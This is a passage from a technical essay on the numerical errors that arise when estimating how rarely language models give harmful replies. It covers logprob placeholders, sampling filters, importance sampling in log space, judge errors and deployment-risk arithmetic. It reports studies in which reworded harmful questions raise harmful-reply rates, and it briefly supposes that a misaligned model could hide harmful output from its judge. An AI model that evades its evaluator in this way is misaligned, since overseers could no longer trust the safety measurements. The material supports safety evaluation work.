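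Skipping the token treats its probability as 1, which in this case makes the text look at least 320 times more likely than it is. The error tends to be worst for the replies a safety evaluator cares about, because the missing tokens are the rare ones, which contribute most of the total log probability.

Substituting some other constant for the missing value is no better. In the vLLM forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, an automated assistant suggests using a log probability of −100 or −9999 for a token outside the reported list. With −100, "are" would get a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when its true probability might be 0.003.

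vLLM also uses −9999 as the default value of the log probability field in its chat responses. A finite placeholder is convenient because JSON, the text format that carries these responses, can't represent minus infinity. But an evaluator can't tell from the number alone whether the log probability was unavailable or the probability was zero. An older vLLM response format allows `None` instead. Adding `None` to a number stops a Python program with an error, which is much safer than producing a plausible-looking total.

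A program should check for the placeholder −9999 before it converts the values in the response to another format. Single precision stores −9999 exactly, but half precision rounds it to −10000 and bfloat16 rounds it to −9984, so a test for −9999 after conversion to either format would miss it.

### Bounding a missing token

The reported tokens limit how probable a missing one can be. Suppose the server returns the k most likely tokens, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_k. A missing token a can't be more probable than the last one listed, or it would have taken that token's place. It also can't exceed R, the probability left over after adding up the whole list. So

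p_a ≤ min(p_k, R), where R = 1 − (p₁ + … + p_k)

For "are", the 20 listed probabilities add up to 0.945, which leaves 0.055 for all other tokens. The last listed token has a probability of 0.0031, which is the tighter limit and gives the −5.77 in the table. In OpenAI's sample response, which lists "Hello" at 0.728 and "Hi" at 0.267 for the first token, the leftover probability is the tighter limit. Any other first token can be no more likely than "Hi", but the leftover probability limits it further, to 0.0045.

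The combined probability of m missing tokens at the same position, such as several ways to begin a compliant answer, is at most the smaller of m × p_k and R.

Subtraction makes R unreliable when one token is nearly certain. Elsewhere in the poem, the model completed "Beneath" with a token whose log probability was listed as 0.000000, with the other listed tokens at −23.4 and below. These probabilities add up to slightly more than 1, so the computed R is negative. The evaluator can still use the last listed token, at −30.25, which limits the probability of any missing token to 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

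The limit from p_k holds only if the server returned the top k. OpenAI warns that the server may return fewer tokens than requested. If it omits some for an unknown reason, only R is a safe limit. One user in the March 2025 thread got −9999 for a punctuation mark and an empty list of alternatives. An evaluator can conclude from that response only that the probability is at most 1.

Both limits apply to the distribution that the server reports. At each position, the reported values differ by multiples of 0.125, the spacing of bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32. Logits stored in bfloat16 are a likelier explanation for this than tampering by OpenAI, which the contributor who posted the poem suspected because the values looked artificially rounded. If the logits were stored in bfloat16, this last rounding could have moved two of them by up to 0.0625 each in opposite directions, so the limit for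 the unrounded logits is 0.125 nats higher, or −5.64.

Replacing each missing token's probability with the limit gives an upper bound on the completion probability. There is no matching lower bound, since a missing token's probability could be arbitrarily small. An upper bound is the more useful of the two for a safety claim, but it can be very loose. If a reply has five missing tokens, each limited to 10⁻³, they contribute a factor of 10⁻¹⁵ to the bound, while the true product of their probabilities might be 10⁻⁴⁰.

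An evaluator may be able to measure the token's probability instead by biasing its logit. OpenAI lets users add a bias b of up to 100 to a token's logit, which multiplies the token's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^b. If a token has probability 0.5 after a bias of 20, its log odds have risen from −20 to 0, so its original probability was about 2 × 10⁻⁹. This works only if the returned log probabilities include the bias, and OpenAI does not document whether they do. An evaluator can check by biasing a token whose log probability is already known.

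None of this should be necessary with vLLM, because the evaluator can name the tokens of interest, or submit a prewritten reply as part of the prompt and request `prompt_logprobs`. A newer option accepts a different list of tokens for each position. If the lists differ in length, the program pads the shorter ones, and vLLM gives the padding a score of minus infinity. This score doesn't refer to any token. It doesn't affect a log-sum-exp across one position, where it adds zero, but adding it to a reply's total makes the total minus infinity.

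### Tokens the sampler cannot choose

Two common settings, top-k and top-p sampling, discard unlikely tokens before one is drawn. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Software usually masks the other tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, then applies the softmax to what remains.

In the Australian example, "Canberra", "The", "It" and "Sydney" had probabilities of 0.657, 0.242, 0.089 and 0.012. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps the first three, which add up to 0.988, and removes "Sydney". The reply "Sydney." then has a log probability of minus infinity. That value is correct for a chatbot with this setting, because it can never give that reply, but wrong for the full model, which gives the reply a probability of 0.0076.

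The chatbot may still name Sydney as the capital by writing "It is Sydney" if the filter keeps "Sydney" as an option after "It is".

Masking also raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens, because the softmax renormalizes over them. With p = 0.95, their combined probability before masking is at least 0.95, so each one's log probability rises by at most 0.051 nats. Over a thousand tokens, these increases can add up to 51 nats, so a reply with no masked tokens can be about 10²² times as probable under the filter as under the full model.

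OpenAI describes a bias of −100 as a ban, but in exact arithmetic it multiplies the token's odds by 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ rather than setting its probability to zero, as a mask would.

An evaluator may be using a filter without knowing it. In vLLM's server code from October 2025, a request that omits temperature, top-p or top-k gets the server's defaults, which the operator can set, so it is best to state all three in every request. vLLM has since added an option that returns the tokens left after filtering at each position, which shows whether a particular token was masked.

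### Raw and processed values

vLLM returns raw log probabilities by default. It computes them from the model's logits before applying temperature, penalties, banned words and filtering, so they do not reflect the probabilities used to sample tokens. Processed values include these adjustments. The operator can choose between `raw_logprobs`, `processed_logprobs`, `raw_logits` and `processed_logits`.

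Even without a filter, the raw probability of a word can differ greatly from its probability during sampling. At temperature 1, "Sydney" has a log probability of −4.42. Temperature 0.5 doubles the logits, which lowers the log probability to −8.14. An evaluator who samples at 0.5 but records raw values will overstate the chance of that first word by a factor of about 41. Greedy decoding is the extreme case because, apart from numerical variation, the model always gives the same reply, even if that reply's raw log probabilities add up to −20.

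Raw values are appropriate for describing the model itself, such as when comparing it before and after safety training, while processed values describe what users of a particular deployment will get. Anyone who samples under one set of settings to estimate a risk under another needs both.

The meaning of "processed" also changed in August 2025, when the vLLM developer 22quinn made the two processed modes return the final values, after temperature, top-k and top-p are applied. As a result, the same setting can return different numbers in versions before and after 0.10.2.

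OpenAI doesn't document which kind it returns, but a short test can show whether the values include temperature. The evaluator requests the first token of a reply at temperature 1 and again at 0.5, and compares the gap between the log probabilities of the same two tokens. In the sample response, "Hello" and "Hi" are 1.00 nat apart. At the lower temperature, the gap doubles to 2.00 nats if the values include temperature and stays about the same if they don't.

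### When every token is masked

Top-k and top-p always leave at least one token, but a bug in the filtering code or a combination of token bans can mask the entire vocabulary. Log-softmax then subtracts minus infinity from minus infinity and returns NaN for every token, which makes the reply's total log probability NaN.

The evaluator may never see the NaN. JSON has no way to write it, so a strict server reports an error and the whole request fails. A script that skips failed requests will omit those replies from its results, and they may not be a random sample. Raw values avoid the problem because the program computes them before applying the filter. The token drawn at that step is still meaningless because there were no tokens left to sample from. The evaluator should discard the reply from that point on.

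### Finding out where a zero came from

A user in the thread on specified tokens posted 20 values for one position. Three were 0.9998, 0.00018 and 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and the other seventeen were exactly 0.0. The field was labelled "logprobs", but a log probability can't be positive, so these were evidently probabilities. A program that treated them as log probabilities would convert each of the seventeen zeros to a probability of 1.

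A mask probably produced these zeros. The seventeen tokens have IDs 0 to 16, as one would expect if many tokens were tied at minus infinity and the software filled the list in ID order. Underflow could also create ties, but the log probability would have to drop by at least 80 nats between the third token and the fourth.

The distinction matters because the zeros answer different questions. If a mask caused a zero, the evaluator has learned that this sampler, with these settings, can't produce the token. That is a true zero, and the full model's probability is still unknown. If the zero or −9999 stands for a missing value, the evaluator has learned only that the token was not on the reported list, and can use that list to bound it. An arithmetic zero shows that the number was too small for the format at some step, and gives no information about what the model can write. (Drawing many replies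 without seeing the token is different again, since it only limits how common the token is likely to be.)

An evaluator can identify an arithmetic zero by recomputing the value. The user who compared vLLM with Transformers in *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs* suspected that vLLM's log-softmax was less stable. With `raw_logits` for the whole vocabulary, an evaluator can compute the log-softmax separately in double precision. If the token's logit is finite, its log probability is also finite. If the raw logit is already minus infinity, the error occurred earlier in the model's own calculation.

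## From one completion to all harmful completions

Suppose an evaluator has a correct log probability of −700 for one harmful reply, which is a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁴. One could object that a probability this small can never matter. If a billion people each sent a billion requests a second for the age of the universe, the chance that any of them got that reply would still be less than 10⁻²⁶⁸.

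The objection is right about one exact string, but a harmful answer can take many forms, and users don't care which one they get. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, yet every shuffle produces an order that was this unlikely. Similarly, most long chatbot replies had a tiny completion probability before they were generated.

In a simplified example, a model complies with a dangerous request one time in 10,000 and otherwise refuses. When it complies, it writes 500 tokens, picking each from five equally likely options, and every combination is a harmful answer. There are 5⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10³⁴⁹, such answers, so each has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁵⁴. That underflows to zero in double precision, so a program that adds up these probabilities gets zero. The true probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁴, so a service that receives a million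 such requests a day would give about a hundred harmful answers daily.

A single completion probability of 10⁻³⁵⁴ is therefore weak evidence about the risk. If the model had only ten harmful answers of that probability, the chance of a harmful output would be negligible. The evaluator needs the sum of the probabilities of all harmful completions, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds terms this small to zero.

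### Too many completions to add up

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write this kind of sum over every possible completion:

P(event | c) = Σ_x h(x) p(x|c)

Here h(x) is 1 if completion x has the property in question and 0 if it doesn't. Log-sum-exp could add the terms without underflow, but there are far too many of them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A computer that checked a billion billion outputs per second would need more than 200 billion times the age of the universe to check them all.

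Adding up the probabilities of only some harmful completions gives a valid lower bound on the probability of any harmful completion, but that bound can be far below the true value. In the simplified model, the probabilities of a billion harmful answers add up to only 3 × 10⁻³⁴⁵.

Working token by token doesn't help either. An evaluator could compute the probability that each unfinished reply will end up harmful by averaging over the possible next tokens, but Yang and colleagues point out that this again requires going through every possible continuation. Before the first token, this probability is the event probability that the evaluator set out to find.

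### What a sample without a hit means

The simplest way to avoid the sum is to draw N replies from the model and count the harmful ones. A judge, usually another language model, classifies each reply as harmful or not. If k are harmful, the estimate is k/N. The calculation doesn't use completion probabilities, so nothing can underflow.

For a rare event, k is usually zero. If the event probability is μ, the chance of seeing no harmful reply among N independent ones is (1 − μ)^N. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for μ gives

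μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

After 10,000 harmless replies, the evaluator can state with 95 percent confidence that the event probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If it were any higher, more than 95 percent of samples of this size would contain a harmful reply. The data are consistent with any probability from zero up to that limit. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion harmless replies. The replies must also be independent, so repeated greedy decoding from one prompt doesn't help, because it normally produces the same reply each time.

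A few hits don't give a precise answer either. The relative standard error is about 1/√(Nμ), so an error of 10 percent requires about 100 hits. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹, that means about 10¹¹ replies, as Yang and colleagues note. With ten hits in 10,000 replies, the usual exact 95 percent interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (Angell and colleagues use this example in a footnote, but print the upper limit as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the lower one. The exponent is evidently a slip.)

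In the paper's own data, 82 percent of the 313 harmful questions put to Olmo-3-7B, an openly available model, got no harmful reply in 10,000 attempts. For each of these questions, plain sampling shows only that the probability of a harmful reply is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴. The true values could be anywhere from just under that to almost zero.

### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

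Importance sampling replaces the model under test, called the target, with another model that produces the event more often, called the proposal. It then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of a reply under the target and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(x) changes nothing:

Σ_x h(x) p(x) = Σ_x q(x) · h(x) p(x)/q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of h(x) p(x)/q(x) over replies drawn from the proposal. The evaluator can therefore draw N replies from the proposal and compute

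estimate = (1/N) Σ_i h(x_i) w_i, where w_i = p(x_i)/q(x_i)

The ratio w_i is the reply's importance weight. A harmless reply counts as zero, and a harmful one counts as its weight.

Suppose 2 percent of the target's replies give Sydney as the capital of Australia, compared with half of the proposal's. If every wording of the mistake is 25 times more likely under the proposal, each wrong reply has a weight of 1/25, or 0.04. About half of the sampled replies are wrong and the rest count as zero, so the average is about 0.02, the target's true rate. Plain sampling would need 49 times as many replies for the same precision.

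The proposal must be able to produce every harmful reply that the target can produce. A top-p filter on the proposal can break this condition without raising an error. Replies that contain a discarded token never appear in the sample, so the estimate comes out too low.

Researchers usually make the proposal by altering a copy of the target. Angell and colleagues shift the copy's internal activations so that it refuses less often, and Yang and colleagues train the copy's weights. Both groups also keep the copy close to the target, because a copy that produces very different harmful outputs is a poor guide to the target's own. Angell and colleagues, for example, can blend the two models' token probabilities or have the target finish a reply that the copy began. These methods require access to the target's weights.

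Importance sampling is decades old, but its use for rare outputs of language models goes back to Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They varied the prompt instead of the reply, and estimated how often a randomly drawn prompt would make a given token the model's most likely next one. The arithmetic is harder for a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, because each weight is then a ratio of two completion probabilities, and both may be too small to store.

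### Dividing one underflowed number by another

Suppose a harmful reply has p = e⁻⁸⁰⁰ and q = e⁻⁷⁹⁰. Its weight p/q is e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which any program can store. But in double precision p and q both round to zero, so the program computes 0/0. NumPy returns NaN, while plain Python stops with an error. Subtracting the logarithms gives the correct log weight, −800 − (−790) = −10.

Direct division fails in other ways when only one of the two numbers underflows:

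| ln p | ln q | Result of p/q in NumPy | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −600 | −590 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| −750 | −740 | 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| −800 | −790 | NaN | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| −740 | −750 | infinity | 22,000 |

A NaN or infinity in the final answer shows that the calculation failed. But if only p underflows, the weight is zero, and a harmful reply is counted as harmless with no visible sign of an error.

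The whole estimate can stay in log space:

ln w_i = ln p(x_i) − ln q(x_i)

ln estimate = log-sum-exp of ln w_i over the harmful replies − ln N

Suppose the proposal produces five replies, of which two are harmless. The three harmful ones have the following values:

| ln p | ln q | ln w |
|---|---|---|
| −800 | −790 | −10 |
| −655 | −641 | −14 |
| −912 | −900 | −12 |

The log-sum-exp of −10, −14 and −12 is −9.86. Subtracting ln 5, which is 1.61, gives −11.47, so the estimated event probability is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

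With direct division, the replies at −800 and −912 produce NaN, and so does the total. A programmer might replace NaN with zero to keep the program running. Only the reply at −655 would then count, and the estimate would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, about 63 times too low. The replies lost this way tend to be the longest, and may also be the most detailed.

N is the total number of replies drawn, including the harmless ones. Dividing by three instead of five would give the average weight of a harmful reply, which is higher than the event probability.

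Both log probabilities have to cover the same tokens, including the end marker, and ln q has to come from the distribution that the program sampled from. If the proposal ran at a temperature of 0.8 but the server returned log probabilities from before temperature scaling, the weights are wrong even though every number looks plausible.

Logit noise also inflates the average weight. Random errors in ln p don't cancel in the average, because raising a logarithm by some amount adds more to the probability than lowering it by the same amount takes away. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the inflation factor is e^(σ²/2). For the 500-token reply discussed earlier, the noise was about 0.3 nats in a dense model, which would inflate the estimate by 5 percent, and 1.3 nats in a mixture-of-experts model, which would more than double it.

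When the original model finishes a reply that the altered model began, p and q are identical for the later tokens. The program should leave those tokens out of the weight, because scoring them in two separate runs and subtracting the log probabilities would only add noise.

### How many replies the estimate rests on

Even a correct weighted average can depend almost entirely on one reply. The effective sample size measures this:

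ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The sums here run over the harmful replies. ESS equals the number of harmful replies if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. In the example above it is 1.3, so the three harmful replies count as little more than one. The squares can underflow even when the weights don't, so a program should compute ln ESS as twice the log-sum-exp of ln w_i minus the log-sum-exp of 2 ln w_i.

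Yang and colleagues show where the sampling error comes from by splitting it into two parts. For an estimate from N replies,

(relative standard error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where r is the share of the proposal's replies that are harmful. D is a chi-square divergence that measures how unevenly the proposal has boosted the harmful replies. It is zero if every harmful reply has become more likely by the same factor. With 1,000 replies, half of them harmful, and D = 0, the relative error is about 3 percent. With D = 9, it is 14 percent.

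Angell and colleagues found that altering the proposal more strongly produced harmful replies more often but also moved the proposal further from the target, which made the estimates more variable. They used a tenth of the questions to search for settings that balanced these two effects.

ESS can be high even when the estimate misses most of the harmful probability. Suppose the target gives harmful answers either as blunt instructions, with a total probability of 10⁻⁶, or as instructions inside a story, with a total probability of 10⁻⁴. The proposal gives blunt instructions half the time but a story only once in a million replies. Out of 1,000 replies, about 500 will be blunt and probably none will contain a story. If the blunt replies have equal weights, the estimate is about 10⁻⁶, with an ESS of about 500 and an apparent error of about 3 percent, but the true probability of a harmful answer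 is about a hundred times higher.

About one run in a thousand would include a story, whose weight of around 100 would raise the estimate to 0.1, a thousand times too high. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that the rare huge overestimates and the many underestimates cancel out on average, but an evaluator who runs it once will almost certainly get a number that is far too low.

Yang and colleagues warn about this in their own method and show that a common accuracy score can hide it. For one token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, their estimates were widely scattered and consistently too low. Yet measured by relative squared error, this was their greatest improvement over plain sampling. An underestimate adds at most 1 to that score, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801.

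Repeating the estimate with a proposal built in a different way is a partial safeguard. If the two results differ by more than their apparent errors allow, at least one proposal is probably missing some harmful completions. The higher estimate deserves more attention, because these estimates usually fail by being too low.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging logarithms

When a program stores probabilities as logarithms, it is easy to average the logarithms by mistake. Suppose users send two prompts equally often, and the probabilities of a harmful reply are 10⁻² and 10⁻²⁰. The chance that a randomly chosen message gets a harmful reply is the average of the two, 5 × 10⁻³. Averaging the base-10 logarithms gives −11, which corresponds to the geometric mean, 10⁻¹¹, and understates the risk by a factor of 500 million.

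The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so this mistake makes a model look safer unless all the values are equal. It also gives the safest prompt far too much influence. If the smaller probability fell from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰, the ordinary average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would drop to 10⁻¹⁰¹.

The same thing happens when an importance-sampling program calls `mean` on the log weights. The correct operation is to take their log-sum-exp and subtract ln N.

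Averaging logarithms is reasonable for ratios but not for risks, because a tenfold lower risk on one prompt doesn't make up for a tenfold higher risk on another. Angell and colleagues average the log-ratio between each estimate and its reference value, and Yang and colleagues use geometric means to summarize how many samples their method saves. In a comparison of efficiency, it makes sense for a tenfold gain on one event to balance a tenfold loss on another.

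### Floors, excluded zeros and a printed 0.0

Zero has no finite logarithm, so it can't be included in an average of logarithms or plotted on a logarithmic chart. Researchers often drop the zeros or raise very small values to a fixed minimum. Angell and colleagues did both when they compared importance sampling with plain sampling.

For each question, they drew 1,000 replies from the proposal and 10,000 from the target, and used the larger sample as the reference. They conclude that importance sampling matches plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They left questions with no harmful reply among the 10,000 out of the comparison, and raised every estimate below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶.

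Leaving out the zeros removes most of the data for the safer models. About 27 percent of the questions would remain for Phi-4 and 18 percent for Olmo-3-7B, judging by how many questions had at least one harmful reply. The smallest reference value that can remain is one hit in 10,000, so the comparison can't confirm estimates far below 10⁻⁴.

It also distorts the low end of the range it does cover. A question whose true event probability is 10⁻⁵ has about a one-in-ten chance of producing a hit and staying in the comparison. If it does, its reference value is at least 10⁻⁴, which is at least ten times too high, and a perfect importance-sampling estimate would look too low by the same factor.

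The floor of 10⁻⁶ does little harm on a chart, where it mainly makes 5 × 10⁻¹² and 9 × 10⁻⁷ look the same. Using floored values in a later calculation would be a serious error. At 2.6 billion messages a day, the floor alone would imply 2,600 harmful replies a day.

Elsewhere, Angell and colleagues print estimates without the floor. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they give 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B and "0.0" for Qwen2.5-7B. They don't explain the zero or describe how they computed the weights. Perhaps none of the replies sampled from the proposal were harmful, or some were but p underflowed. They may also have rounded a very small estimate to zero when preparing the table.

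If the proposal gave no harmful replies, the 3/N rule limits only the proposal's probability of giving one, not the target's, because a harmful reply that the proposal rarely gives could have a very large weight. Zero harmful replies from a proposal are therefore weaker evidence than zero from the target itself. Reporting the number of harmful replies, the logarithm of the estimate and the ESS would let readers tell these cases apart.

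The estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² also cannot be checked by plain sampling, which would need about 200 billion replies to expect one harmful one. The estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the proposal missed the more likely ways for Phi-4 to answer harmfully.

The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions. For the question about gender, the most harmful rewording had an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ for Phi-4, which is 300 million times the original figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from the unexplained zero to 0.14.

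The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a subset of 100 questions was checked by plain sampling. With 100 replies per question, 11 percent of the original questions got at least one harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61 percent of the worst rewordings. The figures were 5 and 31 percent for Phi-4, and 17 and 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording therefore does have a large effect, although this check can't confirm the tiny estimates for the original questions.

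### Testing the methods on events with known probabilities

Checking an estimate of one in a billion requires an event whose probability can be found another way. Yang and colleagues chose events such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a story.

Running the target model normally gives an unbiased estimate of the true probability that a given token appears in a reply. The estimate is the sum of the probabilities the model gives that token at each position, until the token appears. If the token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 positions, one reply gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁹, even though the token never appears. With about a million replies, the standard error was 0.74 percent for an event with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. The method fails in half precision, where such small token probabilities round to zero.

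The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2, a Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues counted an estimate of zero as an infinite error and measured how many replies a method needs for 95 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, their importance sampling needed about 1,100 replies and plain sampling about 92 million. After accounting for training the proposal, importance sampling was still about 950 times more efficient.

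The method saves no computation on common events. For three ordinary words appearing in order, an event with a probability of 0.26 percent, training the proposal made the method take about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling. The advantage also shrank on the larger model. For ten-token outputs in the same range of probabilities, the method needed about 1,450 replies from Gemma-2, compared with 350 from GPT-2. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the presence of a token is much easier to define than harm.

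Dorman and colleagues sample rare outputs with a random walk. They start from one completion, cut it at a random point and have the model generate a new ending. They then accept or reject the new version according to its score, with a bias that increasingly favours extreme scores, and reweight the accepted completions to undo the bias. When the score is a property of the text, such as readability, the model's probabilities cancel out of both the acceptance rule and the weights. The method then doesn't need completion probabilities, which could underflow.

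They tested this on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, looking for completions that were unusually hard to read or had unusually high or low log probabilities. For each property, they compared the walk with 4.2 million direct samples that used about the same number of tokens. The walk reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower and gave narrower relative confidence intervals in the tails. Doubling the walk's length changed some tail estimates by nearly their own size, so those estimates are probably reliable only to the nearest power of ten.

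The walk needs a score that changes gradually. A judge that only labels completions as safe or unsafe can't guide it, because almost every completion along the way gets the same label. Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute, such as a count of words that often occur in unsafe text.

Yang and colleagues ran both methods on five token events, and gave the random walk a score that rewarded text in which the token was more likely:

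| Token | True probability | Importance sampling | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| " mere" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The zeros in the last column occur because the random walk never encountered the token, not because of underflow. Yang and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the standard convergence check detects no problem. The comparison may put the random walk at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it used 128,000 completions per event with fixed settings, whereas Dorman and colleagues generated about 8 million for each property in their own study.

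### Rare prompts instead of rare replies

Evaluators who can't see a model's weights or its log probabilities can't compute importance weights, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text of the replies. Like Wu and Hilton, Eshra and colleagues draw the prompt at random and use greedy decoding, so the probability describes how often a random prompt causes the behaviour.

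One method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. To estimate how often a reply exceeds an extreme length, it first finds a length that replies to a fixed share of random prompts exceed. It then explores prompts whose replies exceed that length, finds the length that the same share of those replies exceed, and repeats this until it reaches the target. The probability of the event is the product of the shares. If the share is a tenth, eight such steps followed by a final share of 0.3 give 3 × 10⁻⁹. Each share is easy to estimate, and the product is far too large to underflow.

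Eshra and colleagues applied this to overlong and repetitive replies from ten open models, and to overlong replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from a mathematical construction based on another model's vocabulary, and the probabilities change when that model changes. The researchers therefore describe their results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence."

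### Errors by the judge

All these calculations assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. Angell and colleagues used a small language model trained for the task as their judge. It scores each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful output that the judge does not detect.

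A judge that misses half of the harmful replies at random only halves the estimate. False alarms cause much larger relative errors when harmful replies are rare. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, plain sampling will give an estimate of about 10⁻⁴ even for a model that never produces a harmful reply.

In importance sampling, a single false alarm can make the estimate far too high. Suppose the target nearly always refuses and the proposal refuses half the time. Refusals then have an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 replies, that error adds about 0.002 to the estimate. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, the estimate is then about 2,000 times too high.

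Numerical error is small by comparison if the program works with logarithms. Its largest source, logit noise, might change a long reply's weight by a factor of 1.4 to 4. A proposal that misses one style of harmful answer can make the estimate a hundred times too low, as in the stories example. More numerical precision would not fix that error or a false alarm. A person can catch the false alarms that affect the estimate most within minutes by reading the few replies with the largest weights.

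## From one query to a whole deployment

An event probability applies to one query, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the deployment risk, the probability of at least one harmful reply over all the queries the model will receive. It is easiest to start from the opposite outcome. If query i has event probability p_i, its reply is harmless with probability 1 − p_i. If the replies are independent, the probability that all n of them are harmless is the product of these factors, so

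deployment risk = 1 − ∏ (1 − p_i)

When every query has the same event probability p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the 100 people who ask about the capital of Australia, it gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.87.

### When 1 − p rounds to 1

Suppose p is 10⁻⁸ and the model answers a billion queries. On average ten replies will be harmful, and the probability of at least one is 0.99995. A program working in single precision first computes 1 − 10⁻⁸. The nearest numbers it can store are 1 and about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so it rounds the result to 1. It then raises 1 to the power of a billion, which gives 1, and subtracts that from 1, so it returns a probability of 0 instead of 0.99995.

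Single precision can store 10⁻⁸ to seven digits, so nothing underflowed here. The program lost those digits when it combined 10⁻⁸ with a much larger number. The cut-off therefore depends on machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can store. Just below 1, the gap is half as wide, and a p no larger than half of that narrower gap has no effect, so the cut-off is a quarter of machine epsilon.

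| Format | Largest p for which 1 − p is stored as 1 | Smallest positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ |
| Single precision | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Half precision | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

Just above the cut-off, the answer is nonzero but wrong. In double precision, p values of 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ both have the same effect as 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is 85 percent too high for the first and 31 percent too low for the second. The error is certain to stay below 1 percent only when p is above about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

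With double precision, a serious risk is rarely rounded to zero this way. At 2.6 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would answer about a trillion a year. If every message had a p just below the cut-off, the program would report zero risk for the year when the true risk was about 6 in 100,000. Single precision is much more dangerous, and PyTorch uses it by default for new decimal numbers.

### log1p and expm1

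The repair is to avoid ever adding a tiny number to 1. The logarithm of the probability that every reply is harmless is Σ ln(1 − p_i), and log1p, the library function for ln(1 + x), computes each term accurately. Its companion, expm1, returns e^x − 1 without first rounding e^x. Together they give

deployment risk = −expm1( Σ log1p(−p_i) )

or, for equal probabilities, −expm1(n × log1p(−p)).

Both functions can work from a series when x is small:

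log1p(x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …

expm1(x) = x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …

Each series begins with x, so a tiny x keeps all its digits. Mächler (2012) notes in *Accurately Computing log(1 − exp(− |a|))* that the statistical language R has had log1p since its first full release in 2000 and expm1 since 2002. Most other languages used for numerical work have both. cppreference's *log1p, log1pf, log1pl*, a reference page for C and C++ programmers, recommends the same combination for calculating daily interest, which is a similar problem because a harmful-reply rate compounds over queries as a small negative interest rate compounds over days.

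In the single-precision example, log1p(−10⁻⁸) is −10⁻⁸. Multiplying by a billion gives −10, and −expm1(−10) is 0.99995. The table compares the two methods for a billion queries.

| Format | p | 1 − (1 − p)^n as written | With log1p and expm1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0.99995 |
| Double precision | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Double precision | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

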